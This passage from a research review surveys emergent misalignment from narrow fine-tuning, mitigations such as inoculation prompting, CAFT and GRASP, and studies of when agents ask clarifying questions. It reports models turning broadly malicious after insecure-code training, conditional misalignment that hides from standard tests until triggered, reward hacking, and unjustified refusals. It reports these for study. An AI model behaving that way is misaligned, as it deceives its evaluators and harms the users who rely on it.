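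Fifteen models, all from the first half of 2025 or earlier, scored between 15.3% and 37.9% on the original 124 questions, where guessing would score 40.7%. They scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. GPT-4o's low score was expected because the team had chosen questions it answered wrongly. But models from other companies also scored below chance, which suggests that the same features mislead them.

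Warning GPT-4o about spurious features helped somewhat, raising its accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning helped more. Yang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated images containing some of the spurious features, and its accuracy on spurious features it had not been trained on rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. However, that test had only about 25 questions, and the model's performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%.

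Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to take the whole scene into account. However, the most obvious answer was wrong throughout the fine-tuning data, so the model may instead have learned to avoid obvious answers. That would also explain why it got worse at ordinary questions.

### Narrow and broad readings of the same examples

Fine-tuning examples can fit both a narrow rule and a much broader one. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, for instance by expressing anti-human views. This effect is known as *emergent misalignment* (summarised in Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025, *Inoculation Prompting*). The training examples fit the rule "write insecure code when asked for code", but they also fit "act maliciously".

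In a control experiment, Betley's team kept the insecure code but presented it as educational, and the broad misalignment did not appear, so the code alone doesn't determine which rule a model learns. Harmless examples can also cause emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues produced it by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not produce it.

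Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. Each example pushes the model's weights partly in a direction specific to its content, such as one kind of security flaw, and partly in a direction that all the examples share, such as a malicious persona. If 1,000 examples are divided equally among ten kinds of flaw and every push has size 1, the pushes towards the persona add up to 1,000, but those towards each kind of flaw add up to only 100.

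In later work, Betley and colleagues described other cases of broad behaviour from narrow data, which they called "weird generalization". Wen and colleagues based a test on this idea, giving OLMo3 about 90 to 100 biographical facts about a historical figure, written as first-person answers. No single fact about Adolf Hitler was enough to identify him, but the largest model gave its name as Hitler about 90% of the time from two trillion training tokens onwards. Its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as who its doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

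#### Training the narrow rule on purpose

Soligo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn the narrow rule without the broad one. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), they used a loss based on KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Such a penalty can keep a model's answers on other topics close to its original ones while it learns the narrow task.

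The narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training tends not to produce it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo's team measured the efficiency and stability of both solutions and found the broad one much easier to reach.

Zhang's team also looked for the narrow solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied the learning-rate schedule. No run reached an equally low training loss with much less misalignment. This search covered one model and one dataset, but it suggests that small changes to training will not produce both readings. Yunis likewise found that penalising similarity between language models gave no clear advantage over changing the seed.

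#### How often the broad rule wins

The reported rate of emergent misalignment depends heavily on how researchers measure it. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment, 59.1% of answers counted as misaligned under one scoring method and 4.0% under another, which excluded incoherent answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

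Superficial features of the data matter too. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect and at first seemed to reverse it with only 40 examples of good advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the lengths matched.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. The misalignment was stronger in larger models (correlation 0.67), so scale may make models more likely to generalise broadly. In most cases the models learned the narrow task first, and stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. Wen and colleagues found that the same insecure-code training made some OLMo3 checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer.

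### Removing a concept during training

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) developed *concept ablation fine-tuning*, or CAFT, to prevent a model from learning an unwanted reading. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Inoculation Adapters*. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, h. If a direction u, with length 1, represents the unwanted concept, CAFT replaces h during fine-tuning with

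h − (h · u)u.

For example, if h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Making the concept stronger no longer reduces the training loss, so the model has to fit the examples in another way. After training, the model runs without this change.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues list results on the insecure-code task for two versions of CAFT, which use different methods to find the directions. The training is meant to teach the model to write insecure code, so a high rate of insecure code counts as success. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 4.0% misaligned answers and insecure code in 93.9% of held-out tasks. One version of CAFT reduced these figures to 0.5% and 84.8%, and the other reduced them to 2.4% and 87.3%.

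CAFT did less well in other studies. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested it as a way to remove the biases that narrow training leaves in a model's internal activity, but substantial bias remained in every model tested. When Riché and colleagues compared methods on nine tasks, CAFT was worse on average than the best methods at suppressing an unwanted trait while keeping a wanted one.

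### Naming the unwanted reading in the prompt

*Inoculation prompting* changes the training prompts rather than intervening on the model's internals. The designer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, fine-tunes the model on the usual answers, and removes the instruction when the model is in use.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

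The likely reason is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of starting an answer in Spanish. The loss on a training answer that starts in Spanish is then −log 0.01, or about 4.6, and training changes the weights to reduce it. If the instruction raises the probability to 99%, the loss is only about 0.01, so training changes the weights much less.

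Another experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this explanation. They first taught a model that an assistant called Alice answers in capitals. An instruction that relied on this association worked as an inoculation after that training but not before.

Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment on three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The educational framing in Betley's control experiment may have worked the same way, by giving the model another explanation for the insecure code.

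#### A test with a spurious feature

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on a task much like the cows and camels example. A model rated restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In training, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern.

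Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious feature. Instructions that named an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, worked much less well. The designer can compare candidate instructions before training by checking how strongly each one produces the unwanted behaviour in the original model. The correlation between this measure and how well the instruction worked was 0.90 in this task and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other comparisons.

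Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter. In a task meant to stop a model agreeing with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a redesigned version of this task and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake, so discouraging agreement does not by itself teach a model to give the right answer.

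Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in a developer's production training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work in which inoculation only partly prevented reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

#### The unwanted rule can remain

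An inoculated model may learn to misbehave only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing in harmless data, training on good behaviour afterwards, and inoculation can each hide misalignment from standard tests. When a prompt contains the right trigger, the model is as broadly misaligned as an untreated one.

If every training example contains the same instruction, the data leave it underspecified whether the unwanted behaviour should depend on the instruction's meaning, wording or general form. Riché and colleagues found that prompts that contradict the instruction, or merely share its keywords, can bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested two behaviours in Qwen models and found that a prompt was more likely to bring the behaviour back if it put the model in an internal state similar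 to the one during training. This similarity was a better predictor than similarity in wording or meaning.

Riché and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by replacing the instruction with an *inoculation adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained to produce only the unwanted trait. The adapter stays attached and fixed while the model learns the main task, and the designer then discards it. The basic version left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting. It also worked for traits that no instruction could produce, such as writing in a cipher the model did not yet know. Its average advantage across the nine tasks is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide.

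### Searching for readings that nobody has named

CAFT needs a direction for the unwanted concept, and inoculation needs an instruction or adapter that produces it, so a person must already know which reading to suppress. Several methods from 2026 automate part of the search for that reading.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, GRASP, relies on the idea that a broad trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example:

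1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way.
2. In each part of the network, find the single strongest direction of change in the weights.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original.
4. Fine-tune it again, subtracting from each update whatever lies along those directions.

The model keeps whatever it had already learned about the trait, but the second training cannot strengthen the trait in those directions. On the insecure-code task, the model trained with GRASP gave no misaligned answers, and its rate of insecure code was still 92.3%. With bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. The team also trained a model on politically right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. Ordinary training raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other topics by 13.7 percentage points, and GRASP reduced this increase to 6.1 points.

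GRASP does not need a label for the unwanted trait, but it relies on that trait being the strongest pattern the examples share and on the wanted task being varied. If the designer wanted a simple, uniform change, such as answering in French, the strongest direction could be the intended one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore advise inspecting the directions before deciding whether to remove them.

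Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, find internal features linked to misalignment by comparing a model before and after it becomes misaligned. They keep the features that can both cause and reverse the misalignment, then penalise any strengthening of them when fine-tuning the original model. This reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of training data, but the misalignment could return with long training. The search needs a model that is already misaligned and prompts that reveal the misalignment, so it cannot find a misreading that nobody has thought to test for.

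#### Finding surprising behaviour in finished models

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for unintended rules in models that companies had released. Developers assemble the data for the later stages of training from many separate collections, which show that a behaviour should occur but rarely specify all the situations in which it should not. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 5 + 8 = 13 as the correct answer.

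Their program, SURF, searches for prompts that cause such failures. It combines descriptions such as "the query is in Russian" into new prompts, has another model score the answers, and then favours the descriptions behind the prompts that drew the worst answers. A second program, TURF, traces a failure to patterns in the training data if those data are available.

When SURF searched for prompts that cause unjustified refusals, all 75 of the final prompts worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only 1% worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts were selected to cause failures, so these figures are not failure rates in ordinary use. Most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of percent of attempts after the team rephrased the prompts, so the failures were not only due to the exact wording.

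SURF finds the prompts automatically, but a person has to describe the kind of failure to look for. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to forecast unintended behaviour before any fine-tuning. When tested on whether training would make a Qwen model favour pandas, its method predicted a rate of 23.2%, and the actual rate after training was 63.4%. Searching the data by keyword and by meaning had predicted no change. The forecast gave a useful warning, but a developer would have had to think of testing for pandas first.

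## 2020 to 2026: whether language models notice ambiguous requests and ask

Finding an unintended rule in training data usually takes someone who already suspects it. An ambiguous instruction is easier to handle in one respect, because the competing hypotheses are readings of the instruction, which a language model can list in words before asking the user which one is right. Alignment researchers wanted questions like this between 2015 and 2017, but worried that a classifier would ask about grey pixels instead.

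Ambiguity in a request is different from ambiguity in training. Suppose a user wants a program that finds the largest value in a list of numbers and text. A model that has learned to help users has a reason to ask what "largest" means, but so does a model that has learned to produce whatever raters score highly, if raters like such questions. The question therefore does not show which goal the model learned. The user's answer clarifies what the program should do but does not change the model's goal.

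### Sampling answers and grouping them

The standard way to detect an ambiguous request resembles query by committee, with several answers from one model as the committee. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, describe how ClarifyGPT, an earlier system by Mu and colleagues, does this for code:

1. Sample several programs for the same request.
2. Run them all on the same inputs.
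3. Group the programs that give the same outputs.
4. If there is more than one group, have the model write a question about the difference. Add the user's answer to the request and start again.
5. If there is only one group, return a program from it.

The request about the largest value comes from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. It has at least two readings:

| Input | Largest number | Largest integer |
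|---|---|---|
| 3, 9, "cat" | 9 | 9 |
| 3, 7.5, "cat", 5 | 7.5 | 5 |

The first input puts both kinds of program in the same group, but the second separates them, so the model can ask whether decimals should count. The method therefore depends on the test inputs as well as the samples, much as DivDis depends on its unlabelled photographs.

Programs can also differ because some contain bugs, so a model's answers may vary even on a clear request if it is too hard for the model. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) defines a request as ambiguous if some solutions meet all its stated requirements but would not satisfy the user. Grouping the answers alone doesn't show whether a request was ambiguous in this sense or just too hard.

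### Choosing the question

Kobalczyk's team chooses questions by expected information gain, as Mindermann's program did for rewards. If n readings are equally likely and the user answers truthfully, a question gains

log₂ n − Σ (nₐ/n) · log₂ nₐ

bits, where nₐ is the number of readings that fit answer a. Suppose the program might or might not count decimals, and might return nothing or raise an error when the list is empty. That makes four readings, or two bits of uncertainty.

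| Question | How it divides the readings | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Should decimals count? | 2 and 2 | 1 bit |
| Do you want the largest integer, with an error for an empty list? | 1 and 3 | 0.81 bits |
| Should I write it in Python? (all four readings say yes) | 4 and 0 | 0 bits |
| Which of these four programs do you want? | 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 2 bits |

Two questions that split the readings evenly always identify the right one, while checking the readings one at a time takes 2.25 questions on average. The last question in the table identifies the right reading by itself, but the user has to compare four programs to answer it. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore favour questions that have few possible answers and divide the readings evenly.

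A model doesn't start with a complete list of possible interpretations of a request, so their method samples candidate solutions and candidate questions. It then works out what the answer to each question would be if each solution were correct, and asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly. They tested it on a guessing game in which GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini had ten yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. The models did better with this method than when they wrote a single question, or wrote five and picked one. Treating the sampled animals as equally likely also worked better than weighting them by the model's own probabilities. The method's advantage was much smaller for GPT-4o mini, the more capable model, so current models may benefit less from it.

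The method chooses a good question once someone has decided to ask. Kobalczyk's team leaves open how a model should recognise that a request is ambiguous and when it should stop asking.

### When every sample makes the same assumption

Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number every time it attempted the MBPP exercise, but the tests expected the largest integer. All its programs fell into one group, so a system that relies on grouping would not have asked a question. Richter and Papadakis call this *semantic collapse* and describe it as detrimental when the single reading is wrong.

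They tested three models on original and underspecified versions of coding tasks. As expected, underspecification increased the chance that two sampled programs would differ on a random test input, on average by a factor of 2.79. But with ten samples, between 50.3% and 73.0% of the underspecified MBPP tasks produced a single group and so gave no signal, depending on the model and the type of change. The models converged on a wrong program in 23 to 55% of these tasks, compared with 10 to 16% of the original ones.

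On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the models collapsed onto a wrong program in 18 to 32% of tasks even with the original wording, and underspecification barely changed that rate. Those failures probably occur because the problems are hard, in which case a user's answer to a clarifying question would not fix them.

Richter and Papadakis also simulated whole conversations, with a language model playing a user who knew the intended program. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1 mini solved 36.4% without questions and 51.3% with them, compared with 75.8% on the original wording. In 23.0% of tasks it returned a wrong program without asking anything. By the end of the conversations, its programs agreed on a wrong answer in 48.7% of tasks.

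The questions concerned only differences between the sampled programs, so the answers could remove disagreement without identifying the right reading. If every program counts decimals but some handle empty lists differently, the model asks about empty lists but not about whether to count decimals. The tank classifier that asks only about brightness has the same problem.

Taking more samples helps if the model sometimes follows the other reading. If it does so 10% of the time, ten samples miss that reading 35% of the time and 25 samples miss it 7% of the time. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it takes about 300 samples to be 95% confident that no more than 1% of further programs would behave differently. Taking that many for each of the 378 MBPP tasks would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $1.30 for one sample per task.

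A model may need to generate fewer options if the prompt asks for variety. Kobalczyk's team measured how much the answers to 330 questions differed across the animals on a list. Ten animals scored 0.57 when the prompt requested a diverse and representative list and 0.46 when it did not. Without that request, it took 30 animals to reach 0.58. *CONTRA* (2026) looks for possible questions about a coding task and runs code to find which answers would change the program's behaviour. Four coding agents chose questions more accurately when it was added to them.

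### Signals inside the network

A model might also represent internally that information is missing, even when its answers all agree. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. They used three kinds of unanswerable question: mathematics problems with information missing, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions nobody can answer.

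The probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions within each dataset, averaging 0.94 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They transferred well between the two mathematics datasets and between the two passage datasets. But a probe trained on questions nobody can answer scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics datasets, so it had not learned a general sign that a question lacks an answer.

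The team then used probes to decide when four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters should decline to answer. In a second test, a user revealed a task's details over several turns. The probe decided when the model should ask for more, and a simulated user answered the model's questions. The table shows the percentage of responses to single questions that were correct and the percentage of conversations that succeeded.

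| | Qwen3.5 | Granite 4.1 | Gemma 4 | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions: ordinary model | 37.8 | 37.8 | 42.7 | 31.5 |
| Single questions: probe decides | 58.9 | 52.5 | 60.9 | 51.5 |
| Single questions: one-line prompt to abstain | 63.6 | 61.1 | 66.3 | 58.2 |
| Conversations: ordinary model | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Conversations: probe decides when to ask | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
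| Conversations: true labels decide when to ask | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Conversations: recap before the final answer | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |

On single questions, the probe scored 5 to 9 points lower than a one-line prompt, largely because its threshold for declining did not transfer to new datasets. In two of the models, it declined nearly all the mathematics problems and none of the questions from one passage dataset.

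Kamiński and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining gap in conversations lies in how models use a clarification, rather than in detecting that information is missing. A system that detected missing information perfectly still did worse than the ordinary Qwen model. Repeating all the user's messages before the final answer beat the probe in all four models, though only slightly in Ministral.

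*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (Regneri, Scheller and Laue, 2026) reports that networks may treat ambiguity and missing detail differently. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models on texts with invented words. "Structalade" stood for either "structure" or "marmalade", which are unrelated, while "papango" stood for either "mango" or "papaya", which are similar. When a sentence also mentioned marmalade, the network's middle layers shifted their representation of "structalade" towards that meaning. The representations of words like "papango" showed no such shift.

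A network may be able to continue a recipe without settling on one fruit, or the two fruits may be too similar for a shift to show up. If the same is true of large models and requests, a missing detail could be harder to detect internally than a word with two unrelated meanings. The experiment used very small models and single words, so it doesn't test this.

### Removing information from long tasks

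Early tests of clarification, such as AmbigQA and ClariQ in 2020, used short exchanges in which a question costs the user very little. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, studied agents that work through many steps, where each question interrupts a person. They built their test as follows:

1. A language model marks the pieces of information in a complete task, such as its goal, a limit, a data source or some background knowledge.
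2. The program deletes one or two of them.
3. Agents attempt the shortened task several times. The results show whether they always fail, sometimes succeed, or reliably infer what is missing.
4. The program discards cases in which the deletion has created a different but complete task. "Find all users aged 18 to 34", for example, might become "find all users".

This produced 285 tasks. For tool-use tasks from MCP-Atlas and coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the table shows how often agents asked a simulated user at least one question and how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

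| Model | Tool use: asked | Success without and with questions | Coding: asked | Success without and with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47%, 78% | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46%, 72% | 12% | 69%, 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

How often a model asks for clarification depends heavily on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in most tool-use runs but rarely when coding. GPT-5.2 asked most often and gained most on the coding tasks, but a language model that reviewed its questions flagged excessive clarification in 38% of the runs in which it asked.

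Pu and colleagues also varied what Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told about the user. When its instructions described someone waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and access to the user raised its average score by 25.6 points. When they described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points, so the extra 142 questions in the first case added only 8.9 points.

#### Gaps that appear after work begins

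Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps in each of the 300 coding and database tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Many gaps appear only as the agent explores. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it saw only the request. Checking a request for ambiguity only before starting work would therefore miss most of the gaps.

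Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it was given all the information and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. The second figure was the highest of the four models tested. Success rate is a harsh measure because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass a task, but the models also missed many individual gaps. GPT-5.4 asked about only 22.7% of the gaps in the database tasks, and nearly half of its questions were irrelevant.

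Training can make models better at asking about ambiguous requests. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions that covered the missing information, and it improved at both asking and solving tasks. The improvement carried over between coding and database work. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent trained to ask when a question is worthwhile. The agent asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time across vague and clear instructions.

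#### Missing goals and missing prohibitions

An agent is more likely to notice a gap that stops its work. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the goal, context or constraints of 48 tasks ambiguous or missing, and ran five models in four software frameworks. Unclear goals lowered the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points.

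Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would let them complete much of the unfinished work, but most of the violations would remain. The test is strict because it sometimes counts violations of rules the agents never received. A designer may forget to mention a rule in the same way, as when nobody told the robot to leave the vase alone. If the agent can finish the task without knowing the rule, nothing prompts it to ask.

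### Too few questions, or the wrong ones

Newer agents still ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks. A language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who reworded each task and often left something out. Average task completion fell from 68.9% with the original wording to 44.1% with the users' wording.

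The agents asked 609 questions, fewer than one for every four runs, and only 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not raise its completion rate on the users' requests, which was 43.4% before the change and 42.1% after it. When an agent scored lower than it had with the original wording, the cause was usually something other than a failure to ask. In 59.9% of these cases, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got something wrong.

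*From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested more directly whether agents ask about what matters, using planning tasks such as assigning nurses. A solver determined which missing facts would change the best plan. Four frontier models uncovered 39 to 52% of those facts, but also 32 to 41% of similarly worded facts that made no difference to the plan.

Useful questions still take up a person's time. *ClarEval* (2026) found that GPT-5-Coder needed an average of 1.5 turns to clarify a coding request and Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4, partly because GPT-5-Coder combined its questions, while Qwen2.5-Coder often noticed a second gap in the request only after the user had answered its first question. Combined questions take longer to read but interrupt the user less often. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that need the same person's attention. An agent can leave that person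 more time for the other tasks by looking up a fact itself, but if it asks, it may be able to continue with other work while it waits.

In ordinary use, some agents ask fairly often. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to Anthropic figures reported by the software company Cosmic. These rates don't measure how many questions were necessary or how many gaps the agent missed.

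Real people also answer less helpfully than the simulated users that most of these experiments rely on. In Zhou's study, when an agent proposed a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Agents would therefore probably gain less from asking real users than they did in the simulated conversations.
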